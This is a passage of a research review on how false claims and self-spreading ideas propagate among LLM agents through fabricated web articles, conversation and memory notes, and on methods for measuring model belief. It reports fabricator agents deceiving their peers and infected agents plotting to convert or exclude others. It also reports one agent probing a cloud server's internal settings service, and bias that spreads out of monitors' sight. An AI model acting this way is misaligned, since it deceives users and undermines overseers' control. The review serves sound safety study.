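| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 30.6 |
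| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 73.2 |

Every model accepted far more claims in the network (33.7–96.0%) than alone (0.0–9.1%). The rates for models asked alone are low partly because the researchers had discarded any candidate claim that another small model, Qwen3-4B, accepted without evidence, but the gap is much too large for this filtering to explain. Bigger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen models, the smallest had the lowest reach.

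A claim's plausibility made a modest difference to its reach. Averaged over the four Qwen models and three network shapes, reach was 97.8% for highly plausible claims, 96.0% for moderately plausible ones, 83.9% for implausible ones and 82.4% for impossible ones.

Some agents used what they already knew to reject false claims. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent rejected the claim about a 20,000-year-old computer in the first round because nobody at that time could have made semiconductors. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent rejected the claim about a largest prime and recorded in its private note that the article supporting it didn't outweigh Euclid's proof. Another Gemini agent accepted an invented OpenAI model called Nano Guava in the first round. It had seen one article and one message, both from the fabricator, and could hardly have known from its training that no such product existed.

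Network shape changed final reach by at most 4.5 points for nine of the ten models, and Yu and colleagues conclude that rearranging who talks to whom offers little protection. Their conclusion holds for networks with a shared web, where every agent can read the fabricator's articles wherever it is in the network. An agent at the bottom of the tree never receives the fabricator's messages but can still find the fabricator's article in the first round. To learn whether shape matters when a claim spreads only through conversation, the researchers would have to run the three shapes with search switched off.

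The network's shape had a clearer effect on timing. Yu and colleagues recorded the last round in which any agent switched to accepting a claim, leaving out claims with no switch after the first round. For the Qwen models, the last switch came on average at round 3.73 in the network with two communities and at round 5.07 in the fully connected one. They suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages and take longer to settle.

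### What carries the claim

To find out which source of information matters most, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B agents in a fully connected network with every combination of conversation, private notes and web search:

| Information available | Reach | Claims accepted by all five honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| Private notes only | 6.6% | 6.3% |
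| Search and conversation | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Search and private notes | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Conversation and private notes | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| All three | 84.4% | 81.7% |

Search alone produced as much acceptance as all three channels together. Conversation alone, in which every honest agent hears the fabricator directly in every round, produced about a third as much. But messages are limited to 30 words, while articles run to 200–300 words and look like outside sources, so the comparison doesn't show that conversation is a weak channel in general.

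In the private-notes test, the agents started with empty notes, received no messages and found no articles, so they could only record their own opinion of the claim and read it back. Because nobody planted a memory, the 6.6% result is not evidence that false memories do little harm. A test of planted memories would begin with a false statement already in the notes and cut off messages and articles.

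The last column of the table shows that, with search only, the five honest agents were unanimous on 84.8% of claims. If they had decided independently and every claim were equally convincing, a reach of 85.0% would mean that all five accepted a claim in about 44% of cases ($0.85^5$). The agents exchanged no messages in this condition, so group pressure can't explain the agreement, but they ran on the same model and sent the same query to the same web. Unanimity in such a network is therefore a poor measure of how much the agents influenced one another.

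Yu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which deceived agents publish articles that deceive others. Their worked examples show agents citing such articles, but the loop adds little to total reach. Reach was 83.1% when honest agents published nothing and 84.4% when they published every claim they accepted. Letting them publish doubts and rejections as well lowered it to 80.4%. With five honest agents, raising the number of fabricators from one to five also made only a small difference, increasing reach from 84.4% to 88.5%.

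This is likely because one fabricator is enough to saturate this web with false articles. It publishes a new article every round, and each agent sees only three search results, so the honest agents' articles add little to the spread. Republication by deceived agents could matter much more on a larger web, where a single false article might be hard to find.

The case of the nonexistent wristband that Chinese assistants recommended in March 2026 is consistent with this account. The paid promoters only had to publish articles where the assistants would search, and the assistants didn't talk to one another, as far as Yu and colleagues describe the case. Yu and colleagues' own test of recommendations, described earlier, reproduces the last step of the case.

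### When the fabricator stops

Yu and colleagues also removed the fabricator at round 5 and let the honest agents continue until round 10. They tested only two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. At every level of plausibility, reach changed by no more than 0.8 points afterward. For highly plausible claims, Qwen3-8B stayed at 95.5%. Keeping the fabricator active until the end would have added at most 2.6 points.

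This result doesn't show where the belief was stored, because the articles and the private notes both remained and either could have sustained acceptance. Two more runs would test each source separately, one deleting the articles but keeping the notes and the other clearing the notes but keeping the articles. The channel test suggests that the articles alone would sustain acceptance in Qwen3-8B. Whether the notes alone would do so is unknown, and this is the most important question for false memory.

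Agents that argue for a view may also have a larger lasting effect if they leave later. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated a 50-round online discussion of abortion among 200 agents modelled on Reddit users, most of which began on the same side. They added 80 agents that argued for the other side and removed them at different points. When the 80 left at round 10, opinion returned to within 1 point of where it would have been without them. When they left at round 30, the lasting shift was 5.5 points.

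He and colleagues say that leaving at round 30 had the same effect as staying to the end. They also report a shift of 12.5 points for 80 agents that stayed, so the size of the lasting effect is uncertain. The simulation also concerns opinions with no correct answer. But it offers a possible reason why early withdrawal worked there. The simulated users responded to recent posts, so the promoters' arguments probably dropped out of view once they left, whereas the fabricator's articles in the other study remained searchable. Yu and colleagues also tried only one withdrawal point, by which time acceptance had largely levelled off.

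### Who writes the false article

Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of the claims when the fabricator was another copy of Claude Opus 5, and 10.0% when the fabricator was Qwen3-8B. The second figure comes from only 100 claims, 25 from each level of plausibility. All five honest agents accepted the same ten claims and no others, so the result amounts to ten successes in 100 attempts. The statistical uncertainty puts that rate at roughly 5–17%, still well below 47.2%.

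Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted fewer claims from the small fabricator. The simplest explanation is that stronger models write more convincing false articles. In one article, for instance, a GPT-5.5 fabricator conceded that information about a company's other products didn't prove that the invented one existed. Llama-3.1-8B instead accepted more claims (81.2%, up from 64.7%), as one would expect if Qwen3-8B is a better fabricator than Llama-3.1-8B.

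A second explanation is that models find text in their own style more credible. The experiment can't rule this out, because it never pairs a strong fabricator with honest agents running on a different strong model. Either way, the main results for the proprietary models describe an attacker with access to a model as capable as its targets. Refusals would rarely stop such an attacker. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write the first false article for 13 of the 540 claims and Claude Opus 5 for three, and the other eight models never refused.

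### Passing an idea along a chain

To show that a belief spreads from agent to agent, an experimenter has to cut later agents off from the original source. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with ideas that include a drive to pass them on. Most of these ideas are goals or values, such as a devotion to whales, rather than false memories in the strict sense. But they spread through the same notes and files, and the study measures transmission one step at a time.

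In the first experiment, six agents share a software project. One starts with instructions to hold and spread an idea, and can only send direct messages. The other five can write code, edit shared files, message one another and keep private notes. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its notes at the end. An automated search had tuned the starting instructions over several generations, so the results describe versions of each idea that were unusually good at spreading.

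Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. Concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems took hold in most of the models tested. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents switched from their programming tasks to a project for translating whale sounds. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents discussed how to convert or shut out agents that had not joined, including in exchanges where both agents had started without the idea. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 runs, an agent sent requests to the cloud server's internal settings service.

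Network shape affected the spread here, unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could then reach the rest. This setup had no searchable web through which the message could bypass that one agent.

The second experiment was a chain. An infected agent meets a new agent, they exchange messages for ten turns each, and the program then wipes both contexts. Only the files on each agent's computer survive. If the new agent's files now carry the idea, it goes on to meet other new agents. Let $p$ be the chance that a carrier infects an agent it meets, and $n$ the number of new agents it meets. On average, each carrier produces $pn$ new carriers, so the idea grows through the network if

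$$pn > 1$$

The value of $p$ depended heavily on which file the agent saved the idea in. Each agent had one file whose contents the program inserts into its standing instructions at the start of every session. For texts that called for a specific action, 88% of infected agents had saved the text in that file, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never raised the subject after waking up. At those rates, an agent that saved the text in the automatically loaded file would need to meet two new agents for the idea to grow, while one that saved it elsewhere would need to meet six. Similarly, in the comparison of HERMES and OpenClaw described earlier, planted text had far more effect in the system that loads its memories automatically.

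An idea could keep spreading after it had lost its original content. In one chain, a call for AI rights turned into a custom in which agents recorded that they had met. In another, a belief in American technological dominance became a remark that agents depend on a particular kind of computer. The rate of infection didn't fall as the content changed. Agents tended to make an idea milder when they restated it in their own words, though they copied some text word for word. Counting the agents that carry some version of an idea therefore doesn't show how many hold the original belief.

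An agent's circumstances also affected $p$. Agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to infect. Having a task reduced spread mainly because carriers turned to their own project files and didn't pass the idea on. Agents were also more suspicious when the program described the contact as coming from a social network. Some models hardly spread these ideas at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the text from its standing instructions and warned the next agent. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all spread.

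A bias can also spread between agents without any of them stating it, so a reviewer who checks their messages for false claims might find none. In *Thought Virus* (2026), one agent's prompt contained words that biased the model towards a concept they had no apparent connection to. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents, but it remained measurable throughout in two network shapes. It could also make the other agents less truthful on a standard test of common misconceptions.

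### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak, so it is a good place to look for ideas that spread without an experimenter's involvement. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of about 1.4 million posts published by March 18, 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they filtered the remaining 700,000 posts by keyword and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the candidates. This left about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts to start something self-propagating.

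They then looked for copies and found almost no spread from agent to agent. In one case, posts contained a request that agents write in a particular forum and repeat the request in everything they posted. Seven accounts that posted on a synchronised schedule produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but activity in the forum died out soon after the seven stopped. The request had apparently spread from the seven accounts to those agents, but not from them to others.

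A mock religion called Crustafarianism did somewhat better, with activity continuing for a while after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular among people, so human owners may have directed some of the agents that joined. Its posts included an instruction to install a package that overwrote an agent's files, and other agents repeated that instruction in fewer than ten posts.

The researchers had similar trouble on their own simulated social network. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's reposts were diluted by unrelated material and did not spread further. Only a hybrid that relied partly on conventional malware spread moderately well, and only on Gemini 3 Flash.

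This is reassuring about messages that ask agents to spread them, but much less so about ordinary false claims, because the keyword search looked for phrases such as requests to repost. It would have missed an invented product that agents believed and mentioned to one another. The survey also ends in March 2026, and agents have become more capable and more numerous since then.

### Misinformation with no liar

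A falsehood can enter a network through an agent that has read a bad source, even if no agent made it up. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same question and let one, two or all three read a passage supporting a wrong answer. None were instructed to deceive. The agents discussed the question for three to five turns, then settled on an answer by voting or by "consensus", which in this study meant adopting the last speaker's answer. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge, and the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

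The study's most useful feature is its baseline. For every debate, Becker and colleagues also took three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of false passages, and chose the majority answer without any discussion. Comparing the two separates the effect of discussion from that of voting, since a debate can look robust merely because two agents that never saw the false passage outvote the one that did.

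That explained the robustness. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7–12 percentage points when the debaters voted, because the misinformed agent could win over the others during discussion. Discussion helped only when two or all three agents had read the false passage, raising accuracy by up to 24 points with voting and 29 with consensus. Even then, a debate among three misinformed agents was 16–45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read the passage.

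Becker and colleagues also asked whether a misinformed agent is unusually persuasive. In pairs of agents that disagreed, they measured how often an uninformed agent (one that had not seen the passage) switched to the other's answer on the next turn. Uninformed agents switched to a misinformed agent's answer no more often than to another uninformed agent's, partly because an uninformed agent that dissents is usually right. But the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers in 50–93% of pairs, compared with 7–39% for uninformed agents, so it had many more opportunities to convert them. It gained 0.17–0.53 converts per debate, compared with 0.03–0.15 for an uninformed dissenter.

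Speaking order also affected how often other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer. They did so in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last in each turn and in 0–17% when it spoke first. Ju and colleagues found the opposite for two of their three models. The difference may arise because an altered agent that speaks last in their chats hears from four unaltered agents before its first message and has no false passage to refer to, though neither study tested this.

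Accurate information can spread at least as well as misinformation. On the common-sense questions, one agent with a true and helpful passage gave the group 48–81% of the improvement that three such agents would have produced, while one agent with a false passage caused 25–28% of the damage that three would have caused. The gap was smaller on general knowledge and absent for one of the models. All the debate results, including these, come from passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading. Those passages lowered a single agent's accuracy much more than the average passage did.

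A group can give the correct answer even when its misinformed agents still give the wrong one. In debates among five agents on the common-sense questions, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer had the right one by their last turn. The majority mostly outvoted these agents rather than changing their answers.

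## How can a belief be read out of a model?

Researchers can't observe an agent's belief directly, so they ask the agent a question or read something it has written, then compute a number from the result. When Yu and colleagues report that 84.4% of honest agents accepted a claim, they mean that 84.4% gave a particular answer to a single question.

The table lists instruments that use only a model's text and the probabilities it assigns to its next words. Researchers can also probe a model's internal activity or challenge its answers to see whether they change.

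| Instrument | What researchers compute | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question: accept, reject or uncertain | Share of agents that accept | Misses small shifts, and the answer can influence later answers |
| Token probabilities on a scale | Average position on the scale | Very different opinions can have the same average |
| Repeated sampling | Share of runs with a given answer, or average stated probability | A consistent answer may be easy to overturn |
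| Open answers graded by a model | Share of answers in each category | Mistakes by the grader, and the wording of its instructions |
| Questions about related facts | Combined score over all the questions | Depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose |
| The agent's own notes | Share of agents whose notes support the claim | Agents don't write down everything they accept |

### Asking directly

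The simplest method is to ask the agent whether it accepts the claim, rejects it or is uncertain, as Yu and colleagues do in every round. This takes little effort, and the result is easy to understand. But reach counts only acceptances, so it stays the same when an agent goes from rejecting a claim to being uncertain about it.

Asking the question also changes the experiment. The program shows each agent's answer to its neighbours in the next round, and the agent summarises its conclusion in a private note, which it reads before answering again. Some agents may keep accepting a claim partly because their notes record that they accepted it before. A researcher could avoid this by asking a copy of the agent and discarding the answer.

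The available options matter too. For one of their measures, Geng and colleagues had models choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, so a model with no view still had to pick a side. They also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and computed how far a model had moved towards the other side:

$$d' = s\,(y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y_{\text{before}} < 50 \\ -1 & \text{if } y_{\text{before}} > 50 \end{cases}$$

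A model that goes from 30 to 45 or from 70 to 55 scores +15, and one that goes from 70 to 85 scores −15. The formula gives no direction for a model that starts at exactly 50, where a model with no opinion should start. Random variation also tends to produce positive scores, because a model that starts at 0 or 100 can only move towards the other side.

None of these questions measures how firmly an agent holds its position. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts claims into those a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgement. It then estimates how probable each believed claim remains given other claims that the model doesn't disbelieve. A claim's own probability predicted a meaningful part, but not all, of this stability.

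### Token probabilities

Before producing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can see how close the model came to answering differently, though not every provider supplies them.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses them in a stance probe with seven options, from A ("strongly disagree") through D ("neutral") to G ("strongly agree"). The prompt asks for a single letter. The researchers take the probabilities of the seven letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute a weighted average:

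$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. The score $b$ is 0 if the model is certain to choose "strongly disagree" and 1 if it is certain to choose "strongly agree". Suppose an agent gives options 3 to 7 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Its score is:

$$b = \frac{0.1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 6}{6} = \frac{4.0}{6} \approx 0.67$$

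Suppose another agent gives "strongly disagree" a probability of one third and "strongly agree" two thirds. Its score is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{6}{6}$, which is also 0.67, even though the first agent mildly agrees and the second is split between the two extremes. Reporting the standard deviation as well would distinguish them, since it is 0.18 for the first distribution and 0.47 for the second. The study saves all seven probabilities, so anyone with its data can check for such differences.

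The score can register a change that would not show up if the agent were asked directly. An agent that assigns 80% probability to "neutral" and 20% to "lean to disagree" scores 0.467. If it later assigns 55% to "neutral" and 45% to "lean to agree", it scores 0.575. The study counts any rise of at least 0.10 over a run as movement, so this counts, although "neutral" is still the agent's most likely answer.

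Several things can distort the score:

- **Rescaling:** If a model would rather refuse or explain itself, the seven letters may share only a small part of the total probability. Rescaling makes that small part look like a complete opinion.
- **Order:** The options always appear in the same order, so a preference for later letters would look like agreement. A constant preference cancels out when researchers compare two readings of the same agent, but it still distorts each reading. Reversing the order in half of the readings would reveal it.
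- **Reasoning:** If a model reasons before it answers, the letter's probability depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. One reading may then look certain even though another would come out differently.

### What the agents didn't say

*Belief Cascades* covers 4,400 simulated runs: two setups, five networks, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), 55 policy statements and two random seeds. The networks have 18 to 42 members and copy the connections between real Twitter users. In one setup, one persuader argues for a statement, such as a ban on new petrol cars by 2035. In the other, two persuaders argue opposite sides. The remaining agents read a feed and can post, comment, like or follow. The program gives them the stance probe after each of ten rounds. The statements are opinions, so a change in stance doesn't show a false belief, but the same probe would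 work for a factual claim.

With two persuaders, each extra post an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a shift of only 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards that persuader's side. An accept-or-reject question would almost never detect a change this small. With one persuader, the association was close to zero and its direction varied between models.

The agents' messages contained few signs of these shifts. In the single-persuader runs with GPT-4o, the measured beliefs of 53.4% of agents rose by at least 0.10 and finished on the persuader's side. Agents reversed a position in only 0.18% of the analysed messages, hardened one in 0.11% and softened one in 12.4%. By the second or third round, 94.0% of messages used at least one of the persuader's rhetorical techniques, such as an appeal to authority or to what others think.

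The figures are not quite comparable, because one set counts agents and the other counts messages. An agent whose belief changes once in ten rounds might mention the change in only one of its messages. Even so, 0.18% is very low. The paper concludes that monitoring text alone would miss important shifts, which is right if the probe is accurate. But the gap would also appear if persuasion made a model more likely to answer "F" on a questionnaire and changed nothing else it did.

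Some evidence suggests that the probe responds to what agents read. For four of the statements, the researchers reversed the persuaders' positions without changing the network. With two persuaders, the reversal shifted the average change between rounds 1 and 10 from +0.093 to −0.141 for GPT-4.1 and from +0.043 to −0.085 for GPT-4o. With one persuader, the average change again switched sign for GPT-4.1, but for GPT-4o it was still positive, though very small. This check used only 32 runs, and one of the four statements went against the pattern.

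A more serious problem is that the prompt includes the agent's persona, which states the agent's position ("You somewhat agree with the statement"), so the probe partly measures what the program has just told the model. The program assigns each agent an initial position according to how close it is to the persuaders in the network. In the single-persuader setup, these positions run from 0.1 to 0.9, but no label expresses disagreement. An agent assigned 0.1 is therefore told that it has no strong opinion, and would probably score around 0.5 on the probe before anyone had tried to persuade it. The paper describes a probe reading before the first round, but it also calls the assigned numbers initial beliefs. If its results use the assigned numbers as the starting point, part of the rise in belief is an artefact.

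The ends of the scale also limit how far an agent can move. In the densest network, 22–52% of agents moved towards a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69–83% in the other networks. The paper's explanation is that conversation among the other agents drowned out the persuader. However, nearly all agents in that network started out agreeing with the statement, some near the top of the scale, so they had less room to rise.

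### Repeated sampling and stated probabilities

A model can give different answers to the same question, so many researchers ask it several times. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability of an event five times per case and averages the answers. Each request has its own context, which includes the evidence but leaves out the possible actions and payoffs, so they can't influence the estimate.

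The average probability a model states for a claim is a different measure from the share of runs in which it accepts the claim. A model that rates a claim 70% likely in every run has an average of 0.7, but it may accept the claim every time when asked to accept or reject it, for a share of 1.0. The share measures how reliably the model accepts the claim, and it can be high even when the model is unsure.

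How often a model repeats an answer also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Xu, Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 to find facts that a model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. At that setting, likely answers appear more often than their original probabilities. If a one-token answer had a probability of 90% and its only rival had 10%, the model would give the likelier answer about 96% of the time. It would then give that answer every time in more than a quarter of 30-answer runs, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that the model assigns some probability to another answer.

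Asking a model for a single probability is sometimes enough to read out its belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's underlying belief about each case from many of its responses, then checks how well one stated probability can replace those responses. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary, and their actions were also less consistent with their estimated beliefs.

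*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's choices. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of being ill, then orders further tests for half of them. If the patients it chose turn out to be ill more often than the others, its choices reflected information missing from the stated 30%. In general, once the stated probability is known, the model's action should not help to predict the truth:

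$$a \perp \theta \mid P_E(\theta \mid x)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\theta$ is the true state, $x$ is the information in the case and $P_E$ is the probability the model stated. If the condition fails, the stated probability can't be the belief that guided the action. Meeting the condition is weaker evidence, because a model that acts at random would also meet it.

### Open answers and their graders

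Open questions don't suggest an answer, but the replies have to be classified. Studies with thousands of replies usually do this with another model or a simple matching rule.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues used both a language model and string matching. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct extracted the answer from each reply, and a program counted that answer as correct if it contained the right answer or was contained in it. This rule sensibly accepts "Viana" for "Marcelo Viana", but it would also accept "Papua New Guinea" when the right answer is "Guinea".

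The paper's accuracy figures leave out refusals. If 12 of a model's 30 replies are refusals, nine are correct and nine are incorrect, its accuracy is 50%, although only 30% of its replies were correct. The accuracy figures therefore need to be read alongside the share of replies that contained an answer, which the paper also reports.

A grader that judges opinions needs written instructions, and their wording can determine the result. For each idea they tried to spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score agents' notes from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as infection, and the criteria for a 3 differed between ideas. For concern about whales, an agent had to go beyond what it had heard, for example by developing a new argument or building a tool. For AI welfare, arguing that AI systems might deserve moral consideration earned only a 2, and a 3 required specific protections or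 policies. For AI supremacy, writing instructions that told other agents to resist human control earned a 3.

Infection rates for different ideas therefore aren't directly comparable. The standard for AI supremacy seems easier to meet than the one for whales, so the finding that harmless ideas spread more easily probably still holds. The "country supremacy" category is harder to interpret because it averages results from different standards for China, America and Germany. The Chinese and American standards required arguments for national dominance, but the German one tested for order, duty and strict hierarchy and didn't require any mention of Germany.

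The obvious safeguard is to check a sample of grades by hand. In *Belief Cascades*, GPT-5-mini labelled the persuaders' messages by rhetorical technique, and two people reviewed its labels for 50 messages and judged 87.3% of them correct. But they saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement easier than if they had labelled the messages from scratch. The check also didn't cover the labels for stance changes in the other agents' messages.

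Grading errors matter most for rare events. Suppose two messages in 1,000 contain a change of mind, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will report about ten false cases along with the two real ones.

### Questions about related facts

A model might repeat an isolated fact without knowing much about it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked about related facts, which they call neighbours. Their collection contains 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight neighbour questions each. Some are yes/no questions about the correct answer's attributes or about what follows from it. Others are multiple-choice questions in which the model must pick the correct answer from similar ones. A language model wrote the questions, other models checked them, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one.

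The neighbour-consistency score combines accuracy on the target question with accuracy on its $m$ neighbours:

$$S = p_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Each $p$ is the share of samples in which the model answered that question correctly. Suppose a model always answers the target question correctly, and answers its four neighbours correctly at rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Then:

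$$S = 1.0 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)^{1/4} \approx 0.52$$

An ordinary average of the neighbours would be 0.70. The formula uses a geometric mean, which gives much more weight to one bad result. If the weakest neighbour fell from 0.1 to 0, the whole score would be zero. With ten samples per neighbour question in this study, one changed answer would be enough to cause that drop.

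A score of 0.52 is also hard to interpret, because a model that knows the target but guesses on yes/no neighbours would score about 0.5, almost the same as one with solid knowledge and a single gap. The guessing model would rarely get all eight neighbours right at once, but taking the eighth root of the product removes most of this difference.

The main evidence for the measure comes from facts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly every time in the original selection, so repeated sampling can't distinguish between them. With one piece of misleading context from another agent, the model's accuracy fell to 49.0% on the 5% of facts with the lowest neighbour scores, but only to 87.7% on the 5% with the highest. Each group had just 36 facts. High-scoring facts were also better known and easier, so some of the difference may reflect how often the model saw the facts in training.

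The fall from 100% to 33.8% described earlier, when the other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer, was measured without neighbour questions. It shows that a perfectly consistent answer can still be easy to overturn. In the main experiment, when all six other agents were wrong, the same model's accuracy was still 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones. Some difference between the two setups must explain this gap, so the earlier fall isn't a general estimate of how often models give in.

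### Adapting the neighbour test to a planted claim

The neighbour questions start from the true answer, so they measure how well a model knows the truth. To measure belief in a planted claim, a researcher would have to ask about what else would be true if the claim were true. For example, an agent that believes the false claim that Sohwa has joined the pop group IVE should give a different number of members than before and include Sohwa when listing them all. For each question, $p_i$ would become the share of answers that fit the false claim.

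The study's questions about misleading answers wouldn't show whether a model believes those answers. If the right answer is Newton and the misleading one is Leibniz, the questions cover true facts about Leibniz, and a model can answer them all correctly without believing that Leibniz is the answer to the original question.

Several other changes would be necessary:

- The researcher should leave out anything that the planted text states, because the agent could copy it without drawing any conclusion.
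- An agent without the planted memory should answer the same questions, since some answers that fit the claim will occur anyway.
- An ordinary average would be safer than a geometric mean, because failing to draw one conclusion shouldn't reduce the whole score to zero.

A low score could still mean either that the agent doesn't believe the claim or that it believes the claim but didn't work out the consequences. The test also works better for false memories that have many consequences. Adding a member to a group changes many other facts about the group, whereas a note that a company books its flights through Northgate has few consequences to ask about.

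### What agents write in their notes

Papadopoulos and colleagues read their agents' memory files instead of questioning the agents. In the shared software project, each agent could write to its file at any time. At the end, the program warned the agent that its context was about to be wiped and gave it one more turn to save information to the file. The grader then scored the final file. The researchers argue that an agent uses this file partly as a private scratchpad, so the file is more likely than the agent's messages to reflect its real goals.

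The researchers had considered two alternatives. Grading the whole transcript gave very noisy results, because agents sometimes played along with an idea in messages without adopting it. Asking questions after the session also failed. Until then, messages in the user's position had come from the program that ran the agent, and some models reacted to the change when a question appeared there instead, so the researchers couldn't measure infection. The paper's main text calls both methods noisy, but its appendix uses that word only for grading transcripts.

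Reading memory files misses agents that adopt an idea without recording it. In the AI welfare runs, DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write to its memory file, which the researchers attribute mainly to its limited capability. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it rejected the idea. Reading memory files may also overcount adoption, because the final warning may prompt agents to save things they would otherwise have left out.

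The scoring would also need to change for ordinary false facts. An agent that believes a false claim about its user's travel provider has no reason to promote it. It would write one plain line, which wouldn't count as advocacy. A grader would instead have to check whether the note states the claim as fact, attributes it to someone or expresses doubt. The grader would also have to ignore lines that an attacker planted, since they show only that the attack reached the store.

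Papadopoulos and colleagues used both files and questions in their chain experiment, where agents met in pairs and lost their contexts between sessions. In a new session, an agent looked through its files and then answered a question that didn't ask about its views. In the test for the AI welfare idea, for example, a user said they were about to shut down an outdated fleet of AI agents and asked for tips. One agent answered that it was the wrong mind to advise on this, and cited documents in which other agents had agreed to treat each other as having inherent worth. A grader scored such answers from 0 to 2. Questions may have worked better here because they looked like ordinary requests from a user.

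With these answers, the researchers could measure the change described earlier, in which some ideas kept spreading after losing their original content. The infection rate they judged from the files showed only that something was still being passed on.

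## Does the agent believe the claim, or only go along with the text?

Suppose an outsider has planted a note in a travel assistant's memory that a company books its flights through a provider it has never used. When the user asks which provider the company uses, the assistant names the one in the note. The assistant may believe the note, or it may instead be obeying an instruction to rely on its memory, playing the part of an assistant for whom the note is true, or reporting the note's contents without judging whether they are true.

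All four explanations predict the same answer, so asking again won't separate them. They predict different things elsewhere:

| Why the agent repeats the claim | Where else the claim should turn up | What should make the agent drop it |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the claim | Any task the claim bears on | Good evidence against the claim |
| It is obeying an instruction | Tasks the instruction covers | A conflicting instruction with more authority |
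| It is playing a part | Whatever it says or does in the role | A request to step out of the role |
| It is reporting its notes | Answers that draw on the notes | Deleting the note, or asking whether the note is right |

An agent can also do several of these at once, and some experiments encourage this. In MANBENCH's later test, for example, the agent is told to rely on its memory.

### What would count as a belief

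Economists get people to report their beliefs honestly by paying them for accuracy. Under one scheme, a person who gives a claim the probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If the person really thinks the probability is $p$, the expected payment is:

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,(1-x^2)$$

The person's expected payment is highest when $x = p$, so any other answer loses them money on average. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model can't collect the money and might not want it. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much about belief. It is less limited now that agents book flights and transfer funds, but nobody has found a way to reward an agent for answering sincerely.

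They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning an internal mark that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and that affects what the model writes. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives only the model's internal activity, not the sentence itself, and classifies whether the model treats the sentence as true or false.

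Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. One is accuracy, which means that readings are mostly correct on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, such as the location of Paris. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the readings may track something else that coincides with truth in the test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

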